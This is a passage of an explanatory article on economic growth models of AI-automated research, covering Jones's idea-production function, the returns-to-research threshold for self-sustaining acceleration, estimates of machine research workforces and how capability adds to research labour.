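# Economic models of AI-driven research: how machine research labour feeds back into algorithmic progress

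## The growth model these studies start from

Economic models of AI-driven research describe mathematically how fast artificial intelligence improves when AI systems do part of the work of improving it. Most adapt an equation from growth theory, the branch of economics that studies why technology and output keep rising over decades. The equation relates the pace of new discoveries to the amount of research under way and the stock of discoveries already made. Economists devised it for human scientists. AI research differs in an important way, because a better algorithm lets the same computers run more or better AI systems, which can then join the research.

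Researchers use the models to ask whether such a loop would keep speeding up by itself or slow down. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call acceleration self-sustaining when it continues without any growth in human labour, computing hardware or other outside inputs. A loop that doesn't meet this condition can still make progress faster than it would be without the loop.

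### Growth rates and elasticities

A denotes the level of some technology. Its growth rate, g_A, is the yearly addition to A (written dA/dt) divided by A. Anything that grows by 10% a year doubles roughly every seven years, whatever its starting size. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If the output is proportional to some power of the input, the elasticity equals the exponent, which is why so much in these models depends on exponents.

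Suppose now that the yearly addition to A depends only on A:

dA/dt = k A^p

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses this equation to sort kinds of growth. The exponent p is the elasticity of new progress with respect to the level already reached. At p = 1 growth is exponential, and every doubling takes the same time. Below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. Above 1, each takes less time, and growth is hyperbolic. With A starting at 1 and k at 0.1, the successive doublings take this many years:

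| Growth | p | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower than exponential | 0.5 | 8.3 | 11.7 | 16.6 | 23.4 |
| Exponential | 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 2 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.6 |

In the hyperbolic case the doubling times halve at each step, so infinitely many of them fit into ten years, and A becomes infinite at the end of the tenth year. This is called a finite-time singularity. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to behave like that. Something outside the equation must take over before that date. A hyperbola can still describe a long period of growth well, much as an exponential describes the early part of an S-shaped curve. Growth faster than exponential also doesn't always end in a singularity. Ord gives the example dA/dt = A log A, which eventually exceeds every exponential but stays finite at every date.

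### Jones's idea-production function

Growth models of the early 1990s, such as Paul Romer's, took the growth rate of technology to be proportional to the number of researchers. Double the scientists, and the economy grows twice as fast for good. The economist Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that this "scale effect" was inconsistent with the record of the industrialised countries, where research had expanded enormously and growth had not. He proposed a modified equation, the idea-production function:

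dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

R is research effort, which for Jones meant people. The constant δ is the productivity of a researcher, and sets the overall pace.

The duplication parameter, λ, is the elasticity of discovery with respect to research effort. It is below 1 when people working at the same time repeat or hinder one another's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". If λ is 0.5, a laboratory has to quadruple its staff to double its rate of discovery.

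The idea-difficulty parameter, β, captures how strongly each advance makes the next one harder to find. When β is between 0 and 1, existing knowledge still helps researchers add more. If research effort stays constant, the yearly addition to A rises as A rises, but less than in proportion. When β is above 1, the yearly addition shrinks as A rises unless research effort grows.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

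g_A = δ R^λ A^(−β)

With a fixed staff, R^λ stays where it is while A^(−β) falls, so growth slows for any β above zero. Growth can hold steady only if R^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β. In terms of growth rates that means λ g_R = β g_A, or

g_A = (λ/β) g_R

Steady growth therefore needs a research effort that keeps growing. The constant δ has dropped out, so more productive researchers raise the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. Since researchers come from the population, Jones concluded that long-run growth depends on factors that economists usually treat as given, including population growth.

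If a laboratory has 100 researchers, λ and β both equal 1, and A starts at 1 and initially grows by 10% a year, the researchers add 0.1 to A every year. After ten years A is 2 and growth has fallen to 5% a year. A reaches 4 in year 30, when growth is 2.5%, and 8 in year 70. Growth slows even though the researchers are as hard-working and able as before, because 0.1 is a shrinking fraction of a growing total. To keep growth at 10%, the laboratory would need 200 researchers when A reaches 2 and 400 when it reaches 4. If λ were 0.5, it would need 400 and then 1,600.

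The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research, and many authors write it as r. It is the number of times A doubles when researchers' cumulative effort doubles once. It equals 1 in the laboratory just described and 0.5 in the version with overlapping work. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* tries to estimate this ratio for software, on the grounds that it determines what kind of growth follows once machines do the research.

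Two differences in notation can cause confusion. Many economists write φ for the exponent 1−β, so a β of 0.2 appears as a φ of 0.8. Ord uses r for 1+λ−β, the exponent on A when machines supply all the labour. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, the returns to research are 2 while Ord's r is 1.5. Both quantities pass 1 when λ equals β, so it is easy to confuse them without noticing.

### The evidence that ideas get harder to find

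If β were zero, a constant number of researchers could deliver constant exponential growth. *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) tested that assumption on data from many industries, products and firms. It defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it, and found that this productivity was falling sharply almost everywhere. The best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Maintaining that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

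*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), the working paper that preceded the article, has figures for the whole United States. It measures technology by total factor productivity, roughly the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. It measures research effort by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Since the 1930s, research effort had risen 23-fold and research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. At that pace, it halves every 13 years.

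Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy at large, by 6.8% a year against 5.3%, but it fell less for each 1% advance in technology, which is what β measures. Chip density grew by about 35% a year, so each 1% advance reduced research productivity by about 0.2%, giving a β of 0.2. The economy's technology grew by only about 1.5% a year, and Bloom and colleagues put its β at 3.4. Research productivity in chips fell so fast because the industry was expanding its research so quickly and its technology was advancing so far.

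With a fixed research staff, one doubling of chip density would lower its growth rate by about 13% (β = 0.2), while one doubling of economy-wide productivity would lower its growth rate by more than 90% (β = 3.4). Bloom and colleagues leave out duplication by setting λ to 1, so the returns to research are the inverse of β: 5 for chips and about 0.3 for the economy. Epoch AI takes a figure of 0.32 for the economy from the published article, but its own replication gave a median of 0.25.

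The results are less consistent in some of the smaller cases. Most estimates of β for crops lie between 2.5 and 7.2, but research productivity in cotton rose on one of two measures. In cancer research, the years of life saved per publication or clinical trial rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s before falling. Bloom and colleagues allow that ideas in some fields may get easier to find at first, a possibility that matters for a field as young as modern AI.

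Economists have argued about what these results mean, but an essay for the OECD found considerable agreement on the data, which show that constant research effort has not produced constant proportional gains. This literature defines an "idea" as a percentage improvement, and Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title would have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Researchers could therefore be making as many useful discoveries as ever, with each one adding a smaller fraction to what is already known. Proportional improvement is still the right measure for the AI models, because they also depend on growth rates. But β ranges from 0.2 to about 7 across fields, so researchers cannot take a value for AI from the rest of the economy and have had to estimate one from AI's own record.

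### Algorithmic efficiency and the uses of computing power

To apply the equation to AI, Cunningham and colleagues define A as algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a system to a given level of performance. A doubles when the computing power needed halves. As a simple measure, they use the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, at predicting text. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A doubled about every nine months. They note that a fuller measure would also account for what models can do beyond predicting text, and for the fact that some improvements help more at large scale than at small.

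Other authors mean the efficiency of running a finished system, for example how many hours of human-equivalent research a given amount of computation yields. A technique that makes training cheaper does not necessarily make the trained model cheaper to run, and the running cost determines how many machine researchers a laboratory can afford.

Computing power (compute) enters the models in three places. Training compute (T) is used to produce the systems that a company deploys. Together with algorithmic efficiency, it determines capability (C), meaning how good a system is at its tasks rather than how cheaply it runs. Inference compute (K) runs the trained systems, and when these work as researchers, it takes the place of headcount in Jones's equation. Experiment compute (E) is used to test research ideas, because a human or machine engineer who thinks of a new training method has to try it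 to find out whether it is better. Research effort (R) is a mixture of human labour, machine labour and experiments. How these inputs combine is among the most disputed questions in this literature, because a shortage of any one could hold back the rest.

### Where the idea of the loop came from

The idea that machines might improve machines is much older than this growth model. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

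Good's conclusion does not follow from his premise. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 50% better than itself, the second improves on that by 25%, the third by 12.5%, and so on, with the gain halving each time. Every machine designs a better one, as Good requires, but none ever reaches 2.4 times the starting level. Diminishing returns can produce this pattern. In Jones's equation, a better machine raises R, but it also raises A, which makes the next step harder. Whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is larger. Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection to Good and add that a shortage of some other input could also break the loop.

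Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, had already recast Good's claim as a question about the returns on reinvested thinking. He compared it to a nuclear pile, whose behaviour depends on how many further neutrons each fission sets off on average. If the average is below one, the reaction dies away. In the first man-made chain reaction, in 1942, the average was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky leaned towards high returns but treated their size as an open problem.

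Equations for the loop came earlier, from Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. Write c for the size of the computer science community, counting machines, with 1 as its starting size, x for the computing power a dollar buys, and s for yearly spending on machine researchers. Solomonoff's two equations are then

dc/dt = s x

(dx/dt)/x = a c

Each dollar of spending adds more machine scientists as computers get cheaper, and computers get cheaper faster as the number of scientists grows. He chose the constant a so that a community of the original size would double x every four years. With any positive level of spending, the community then becomes infinite in a finite time. At s = 1, which is enough spending to add the equivalent of the whole human community in the first year at starting prices, this takes 4.6 years. With a hundredth of that spending, it still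 takes only 21.5 years.

Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that such results usually mean the equations have broken down, and that the fall in computing costs had depended on a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, which might not continue. He did think the community would very likely grow a hundredfold before the breakdown. In Jones's notation, his model sets λ to 1 and β to 0, so it has no diminishing returns. In an afterthought, he suggested that large machines might do even better than λ = 1, because their parts communicate much more fully than human colleagues can. Later evidence went against a β of zero, but of the cases Bloom and colleagues measured, computer chips, the technology Solomonoff was writing about, came closest to it.

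Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, brought this line of thought into growth theory. They put automation inside the idea-production function, so that machines take over some research tasks and people keep the rest. They also draw on the economist William Baumol's work on "cost disease" to argue that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

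## The feedback loop when machines do all the research

The loop is easiest to analyse if AI systems can do every task in AI research. The amount of research then depends only on how much computing power the machine researchers have and how efficiently they use it. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, asked what would happen if the stock of hardware stopped growing at that point, so that any further acceleration had to come from better software.

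Their toy model begins with one machine researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers. The next doubling takes six papers, which the two researchers write in three months. The one after that takes 18, which four researchers write in four and a half months. The number of researchers doubles each time but the number of papers needed triples, so every doubling takes 50% longer than the last.

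Suppose instead that the work needed for each doubling rises by only half each time, from two papers to three and then to 4.5. The doublings now take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and infinitely many of them fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both versions. Progress speeds up if the work needed for each doubling grows by a smaller percentage than the workforce, and slows down if it grows by a larger one.

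### Putting machine researchers into the equation

Jones's idea-production function makes this precise. Let K be the inference compute available for research, measured by the number of machine researchers it could run when A equals 1. Research effort is then

R = K A

A has to mean the efficiency of running the systems here, not of training them. Substituting K A for R in the idea-production function gives

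dA/dt = δ (K A)^λ A^(1−β) = δ K^λ A^(1+λ−β)

A 1% rise in A now changes the rate of discovery in two ways: by 1−β per cent through the stock of knowledge, as it did with human researchers, and by a further λ per cent through the larger machine workforce. Cunningham and colleagues add the elasticities along all such paths and compare the total with 1. Here the total is 1+λ−β, which exceeds 1 when λ is larger than β.

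Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

g_A = δ K^λ A^(λ−β)

With K fixed, growth accelerates as A rises if λ is larger than β, that is, if the returns to research, r = λ/β, exceed 1. At r = 1 growth is exponential, and below 1 it slows. With a fixed human staff, the exponent on A in this equation was −β. Automation raises it by λ, which may not be enough to make it positive, so full automation does not guarantee an acceleration.

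Neither K nor δ appears in the condition. Doubling a laboratory's inference compute multiplies its growth rate by 2^λ, whether r is 0.5 or 2, but doesn't change whether the loop fades or accelerates. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar result with a different model, in which improvements take time to feed back into research. In that model, more computing power, money or human effort can speed up progress without changing whether the loop amplifies itself.

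### The solution in each case

Let A₀ be the level of A when machines take over all the research, and g₀ its growth rate just afterwards. If λ and β differ, the solution is

A(t) = A₀ [1 − (λ−β) g₀ t]^(−1/(λ−β))

When r exceeds 1, the term in square brackets shrinks as time passes and reaches zero at

t* = 1 / [(λ−β) g₀]

At that date A becomes infinite, which is the finite-time singularity. Until then, the growth rate is g₀/(1 − t/t*). It reaches twice its starting value halfway to the singularity, ten times after 90% of the time, and a hundred times after 99%. Most of the acceleration therefore comes shortly before the singularity, where the equation is least believable.

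When r equals 1, the solution is the exponential A₀ e^(g₀t). It seems very unlikely that r would be exactly 1, but Eth and Davidson suggest that people might keep progress close to exponential by restraining it whenever it speeds up and easing the restraints when it slows, much as governments imposed and lifted restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic.

When r is below 1, the bracket grows with time, and A eventually rises in proportion to t^(1/(β−λ)). A passes every finite level if research continues long enough, but its growth rate falls towards zero.

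In all three cases, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

The same threshold holds when progress is uneven. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, replace the continuous flow of discoveries with separate improvements that arrive at random times. In their model, A cannot become infinite in finite time if r is 1 or less. If r exceeds 1, A is certain to do so, and chance affects only the date.

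### A worked example

In a supplement to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) put numbers into this equation. They take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of central estimates for three branches of AI research, so r is about 1.39. For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency.

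The difference λ−β is 0.39. Each doubling of A therefore raises the growth rate by 31%, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Growth reaches ten times its starting rate after about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine, which take about 17 months in total. By then, a year's progress at the original pace would take about five weeks.

With λ = 0.6 and β = 1, r is only 0.6, and each doubling takes 1.32 times as long as the last. The table gives times in months, and the first doubling again takes 4.5 months.

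| Doubling | Length, r = 1.39 | Total so far, r = 1.39 | Length, r = 0.6 | Total so far, r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 | 7.8 | 18.3 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 | 13.6 | 42.3 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.1 | 23.8 | 84.0 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 | 41.4 | 156.7 |

A 512-fold improvement (nine doublings) takes less than a year and a half in one case and 13 years in the other. At the end of the 13 years, A is growing at about a twelfth of its original rate.

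Li and colleagues calculate that the accelerating example reaches its singularity at 19.0 months if the first doubling takes 4.5 months. They also show that the date depends on what "doubling time" means. If 4.5 months is instead the doubling time implied by the initial growth rate, the first doubling takes 3.9 months, because growth speeds up during it, and the singularity comes at 16.65 months. They present these dates as illustrations, not forecasts.

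A λ of 1.40 is unusual. It means that doubling research effort more than doubles the rate of discovery, whereas duplicated work would make the rate less than double. The ratio r does not show this. If λ and β were both half as large, r would still be 1.39, but each doubling would take 87% as long as the last, and tenfold speed would arrive after 32 months instead of 17. So r determines whether progress accelerates, while λ−β determines how quickly the acceleration builds up.

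The example also begins at today's pace, although the research workforce might be far larger than today's. In the same supplement, Chan and colleagues divide the amount of text OpenAI's computers could generate in a day by the amount an AI system generates to do a day of human research. This gives the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, assuming expert-level systems cost about as much to run as current ones. If a workforce of that size shortened the first doubling to one month, every later step would shrink in proportion. Progress would then reach ten times its starting rate, itself faster than today's, in under four months.

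### Close to the threshold

As r falls towards 1, the date of the singularity moves back without limit, so a loop just above the threshold looks for a long time much like one just below it. With λ = 1 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, A rises 55-fold in two years if β = 0.95, 40-fold if β = 1, and 31-fold if β = 1.05. In the 0.95 case, the singularity comes 11 years after the start. Over a short period, the starting speed matters more than whether r is above or below 1.

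This makes it hard to tell from the pace of progress whether a loop sustains itself. Burtsev points out that heavy investment can produce rapid progress in a subcritical system, while a system that has just crossed the threshold may accelerate too gradually to notice. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to measure separately how strong the feedback is and how much harder research is getting.

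### What a subcritical loop can do

With r below 1, the loop can still add a great deal to the speed of progress. Suppose that companies keep adding hardware, so that K grows at a steady rate g_K. Research effort is the product of K and A, and its growth rate is therefore the sum of theirs:

g_R = g_K + g_A

On a steady path, A grows at r times the growth rate of research effort, as it does in Jones's model. Putting the two together gives g_A = r (g_K + g_A), or

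g_A = [r / (1−r)] g_K

Without the feedback, research effort would grow only as fast as the hardware, and A would grow at r g_K. The feedback multiplies this rate by 1/(1−r). An extra 1 per cent of inference compute eventually raises A by r per cent through the added research. The more efficient software then enlarges the research workforce by r per cent, which raises A by a further r² per cent. If r is below 1, the total gain in A is r + r² + r³ + … = r/(1−r) per cent. If r is 1 or more, the sum is infinite and no steady growth path exists.

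If inference compute doubles every 12 months and r is 0.5, A also doubles every 12 months, compared with every 24 months without the feedback. If r is 0.8, A doubles every three months, compared with every 15. If r is 0.9, A doubles about every 40 days. In this range, an error of 0.1 in an estimate of r can change the predicted growth rate by more than a factor of two.

A loop that starts below its steady rate also speeds up as it approaches that rate. So progress can accelerate while companies are still adding chips, even if r is below 1. If they stopped, growth would begin to fade.

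Even with fixed hardware, a subcritical loop does better than a fixed human staff. With λ = 0.6 and β = 1, human researchers would add the same amount to A every year, so in the long run A would rise in proportion to time. With machine researchers, it rises in proportion to time to the power of 2.5. This exponent is larger than the one for human researchers by the same factor of 1/(1−r). When the research runs ten times as long, A therefore improves about 300-fold instead of tenfold.

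### The argument that put r at the centre

Eth and Davidson asked whether software improvements alone could sustain an intelligence explosion, with hardware held fixed. This avoided an objection skeptics had often raised, that designing and manufacturing better chips takes years. Their argument starts with AI systems that could do the work of any remote research worker at a leading AI company.

Training a system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company can use the same hardware to run many copies once training is finished. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the hardware needed to train a leading system could then run probably hundreds of thousands of copies, and they expected this number to reach many millions within a few years. They guessed that such a workforce might cut the doubling time of AI software efficiency from about six months to one or two.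 This speed-up requires only a sudden growth in the amount of research and would happen whatever the value of r. They acknowledged that the first such systems might need so much computation for each task that the workforce would start out much smaller, but they expected efficiency gains to reduce that requirement soon afterwards.

The value of r determines whether the faster pace then increases or fades. For r = 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, they calculated that the next doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Although progress slows, software still improves about 30-fold in the first year, which they thought roughly comparable to the yearly progress of leading systems at the time from software and hardware together. For r = 3, the doublings after the first would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Both calculations set λ to 1, which leaves out duplication. Including duplication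 would bring both paths closer to the exponential one.

Researchers can estimate r before any automation has taken place, which made it useful for the debate. The model assumes that r is the same for human and machine researchers. If software in some field has doubled more often than the cumulative human research behind it, r is above 1 there. Eth and Davidson compared the two rates in several fields of computing and concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, although the data left wide uncertainty. They therefore thought it plausible that AI systems would keep improving faster and faster on fixed hardware. They argued that AI researchers might find ways around two possible obstacles, the shortage of computing power for experiments and the months needed to train each new system.

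The argument shifts the disagreement from chips to a number that researchers can look for in historical records, but it assumes that those records measure the right thing. Eth and Davidson count any gain in capability as a "doubling" of software if it adds as much to the output of machine researchers as doubling their efficiency would. This makes R = K A true by definition once machines do all the research. Past data, however, mostly show how much less compute it took to train systems to a given standard, and Chan and colleagues note that nobody knows whether research yields similar returns in reducing the compute needed to run them.

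### What the result assumes

The results of these models depend more on full automation than on any other assumption. If people still have to do even a small share of the tasks, research effort no longer rises in proportion to the number of machine researchers, and those tasks can hold back the rest. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) criticises earlier papers for starting from a fully automated laboratory when researchers can already observe how fast AI is taking over research tasks.

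The equation also assumes that a larger number of machine researchers can always make up for lower ability. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The error could make the feedback look too strong, because many copies of a mediocre system might achieve little, or too weak, because a more capable system might contribute far more than its efficiency suggests. Ord argues that the model describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence, and that it may be a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

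The model's only input is labour, so it leaves out data and the compute used for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) found that labour could replace compute under one way of modelling data from four AI companies, but not under another. In the model, every improvement also takes effect at once, with no time spent training or testing the next system.

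Finally, λ and β stay constant however far A rises. Eth and Davidson defend this by arguing that researchers find the easier ideas first and that each idea tends to improve software by a certain percentage. They cite industries such as solar panels, where for several decades costs have fallen by a steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. Physical limits must eventually push r below 1, but nobody knows how far away those limits are. Chan and colleagues add that economists have checked these equations mainly against growth of a few per cent a year, far slower than the growth the models predict for AI. Eth and Davidson concede that their evidence for a constant r is mostly indirect and that a mistake here could overturn their conclusion.

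## How inference compute and capability become research labour

To use the formula R = K A, an economist needs an estimate of K, the number of machine researchers that the available hardware can run, and a rule for comparing researchers of different ability. Estimating K is mostly arithmetic, although the answers vary widely. Comparing ability is harder, because nobody has measured well how much a more capable system adds to research.

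### Counting machine researchers

The estimate of 2 million to 200 million researchers by Chan and colleagues starts from tokens, the words or parts of words in which language models read and write text. OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10^13 of them a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, AI systems wrote an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. The central figure is therefore

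10^13 tokens a day / (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researchers

That is 20 million, while leading AI companies employ thousands. The range comes from varying the number of tokens per researcher-day tenfold in either direction.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) shows how much an estimate of the number of digital workers depends on how it converts tokens to workers. It estimates that OpenAI's models produce about 19 trillion tokens a day, based on the number of chips running them and on ChatGPT's message traffic. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in a working day, so counting one machine token as one human token gives 80 million workers. But GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, the same output is equivalent to 2.4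 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a median estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. Dividing the chips' computing power by an estimate of the human brain's gives only about 100,000 workers.

All these figures describe a potential workforce. They apply only to tasks that AI systems can already do, and they include computing power that now serves customers. OpenAI's researchers have used far less machine labour. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, the company counted 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, or 24.8 hours of running time by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Because this figure measures running time, three hours spent on a failed approach count as much as three hours spent on a successful one.

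GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* explains why expert-level systems might need more computation to run than today's, contrary to the estimate's assumption. Companies can improve a system's performance by letting it compute for longer on each request, but the same hardware then runs fewer copies. If expert research took 100 times as much computation per copy, the estimate would fall from 20 million researchers to 200,000.

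In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

### Adding ability to numbers

A better training method can produce a more capable system that costs just as much to run. The number of researchers then stays the same, but each of them is better at the job. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by writing the machine workforce, N, as

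N = K C^γ

K is inference compute, C is capability, and the exponent γ measures how much capability adds to research labour relative to the number of copies. If γ is 0.2, a 1% rise in capability adds as much research labour as 0.2% more copies.

Capability in turn depends on A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. A now has to mean the efficiency of training, so doubling it has the same effect on capability as doubling training compute. This equivalence is useful because researchers have good data on what happens when training compute grows.

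Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They define C as e^ECI, so each additional point multiplies C by about 2.7. Across past models, a 1% rise in training compute was associated with a rise of about 6.5% in C, equivalent to about 15 index points for a tenfold rise in compute.

The same 6.5 applies to algorithmic efficiency only if better algorithms help equally at every scale. If some of them help only in larger training runs, 6.5 overstates what they add while training compute stays fixed.

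The value of γ comes from Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023). It examined several ways of getting more out of a trained model by using more computation when the model answers, such as sampling many answers and selecting the best. For most language tasks, it estimated that 10 to 100 times as much inference compute could make up for training with a tenth of the compute. A tenfold rise in training compute is therefore worth between one and two tenfold rises in inference compute, so

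6.5 γ = 1 to 2

and γ lies between about 0.15 and 0.3. One more point on the index is then worth 16% to 35% more copies.

Later models seem to fit this range. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compared models trained with different amounts of compute on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. One model needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,000, about 14 times as many, to match the score of a model trained with ten times the compute.

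However, these comparisons measure something slightly different from what the growth model needs. They show how much extra computation on one question makes up for a weaker model, but a laboratory with more inference compute can also set more AI researchers to work on different questions. Cunningham and colleagues add that they calculated γ by dividing a result from one study by a result from another, and the two studies used different tasks and different generations of models.

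### Why the unit of capability does not matter

Inference compute is measured in operations per second and algorithmic efficiency in multiples of computing power saved, but capability has no natural unit, so "twice as much capability" has no fixed meaning. Measuring capability as e^ECI is a convention, and the 6.5 figure depends on that choice.

If C were e^(ECI/10) instead, a 1% rise in training compute would raise C by only 0.65%, but each 1% rise in C would represent a larger improvement and be worth ten times as many extra copies. γ would then lie between 1.5 and 3, and its product with 0.65 would again be 1 to 2. Cunningham and colleagues note that, for this reason, the overall strength of the loop does not depend on the scale used for C. The product is the number of tenfold increases in inference compute that one tenfold increase in training compute can replace.

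Whether capability accelerates depends on the scale used to measure it. If algorithmic efficiency, A, grows by a steady percentage each year, e^ECI also grows by a steady percentage, while ECI rises by a steady number of points and so by a shrinking percentage. Claims about acceleration are clearer when they refer to A.

### Multiplying along a loop and adding loops together

In this model, a better algorithm makes training more efficient, which makes the next system more capable and so raises research effort. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of this chain by multiplying the elasticities of its links, so one weak link can weaken the whole chain even if the others are strong. If a 1% rise in A raises C by 6.5%, and a 1% rise in C raises research effort by 0.1%, then a 1% rise in A raises research effort by 0.65%.

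The strengths of separate chains add up, as in the model of full automation. Let m be the percentage rise in capability when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, and h the percentage rise in research effort when capability rises by 1%. The stock of past discoveries contributes 1−β and the chain through capability λ h m, so the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

(1−β) + λ h m > 1

Subtracting 1−β from both sides and dividing by β gives

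(λ/β) × h × m > 1

The three factors are the returns to research (r), the response of research effort to capability, and the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency (A). When machines do all the research and each 1% rise in A adds 1% to their labour, the product of the last two factors, h × m, equals 1, and the condition reduces to r > 1.

The response of effort to capability, h, is the hardest of the three to measure. Earlier authors, including Eth and Davidson, tried to specify exactly how human labour, machine labour and experiments combine. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that anyone knows enough about how people and AI systems differ to do this. They point out that the condition requires only the elasticity, which researchers might measure directly by testing how much more research gets done with a better system. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*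 (2025) uses the term "marginal returns to intelligence" for a similar idea and relates it to the share of tasks that AI performs, its productivity at them and the strength of bottlenecks.

### How much a laboratory would have to spend on inference

An AI company's accounts can be used to estimate h indirectly. Suppose the company divides its research budget among staff, experiments and inference to get as much research as possible. An extra dollar must then buy the same amount of research wherever it is spent, because otherwise the company would move money to the more productive use. The elasticity of research effort with respect to each input therefore equals that input's share of spending. For example, if inference takes 20% of the budget, 1% more inference raises research effort by 0.2%.

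Let S_K be the share that goes to inference compute. A 1% rise in capability adds as much machine labour as γ per cent more copies, so

h = γ S_K

Even if companies don't divide their budgets perfectly, the shares reflect what their managers believe about the value of each input, which is still some evidence of that value.

With a capability response of 6.5, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes

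r × γ × S_K × 6.5 > 1

Cunningham and colleagues take r to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to have tripled each year. If γ is 0.3, inference must take more than 51% of research spending. If γ is 0.15, the left side reaches only 0.975 even when inference takes the whole budget, so no share is large enough. The table also includes a lower and a higher value of r.

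| γ | Share needed, r = 0.7 | Share needed, r = 1 | Share needed, r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Impossible | Impossible | 68% |
| 0.2 | Impossible | 77% | 51% |
| 0.3 | 73% | 51% | 34% |

The shortfall at γ = 0.15 is small, and the product would be almost exactly 1 without rounding. But even a product of 1 would leave no money for people or experiments.

Companies don't publish S_K. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on AI agents by mid-August 2026, which is about $150,000 over 250 working days. For this to be 51% of research spending, the researcher's pay and experiments together would have to cost about $144,000 a year, which is implausibly low for a leading AI company. The comparison is rough, because a few heavy users could raise the average well above the median, but it suggests a share below the thresholds in most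 of the table. Cunningham and colleagues also try to estimate h from the productivity gains that engineers report, and again get a value below the threshold.

### Running more copies as a second loop

The thresholds in the table include only gains in capability. They leave out improvements that let trained systems run on less compute, although those improvements were the only source of feedback in the formula R = K A.

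In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues add gains in inference efficiency as a separate feedback loop. In this version, research raises both training efficiency, which makes each machine researcher better, and inference efficiency, which lets the same chips run more of them. The loops reinforce each other, because a more capable system can find ways to run models with less compute, and the additional copies can then work on training methods. The strengths of the two loops add up, so the inference loop can push the total above 1 when the training loop is too weak to do so alone.

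A simple case shows how much this could matter. Suppose that research improves both kinds of efficiency at the same rate and with the same returns. When both rise by 1%, the machine workforce gains 1% from additional copies and 6.5γ per cent from greater ability. The condition becomes

r × S_K × (1 + 6.5γ) > 1

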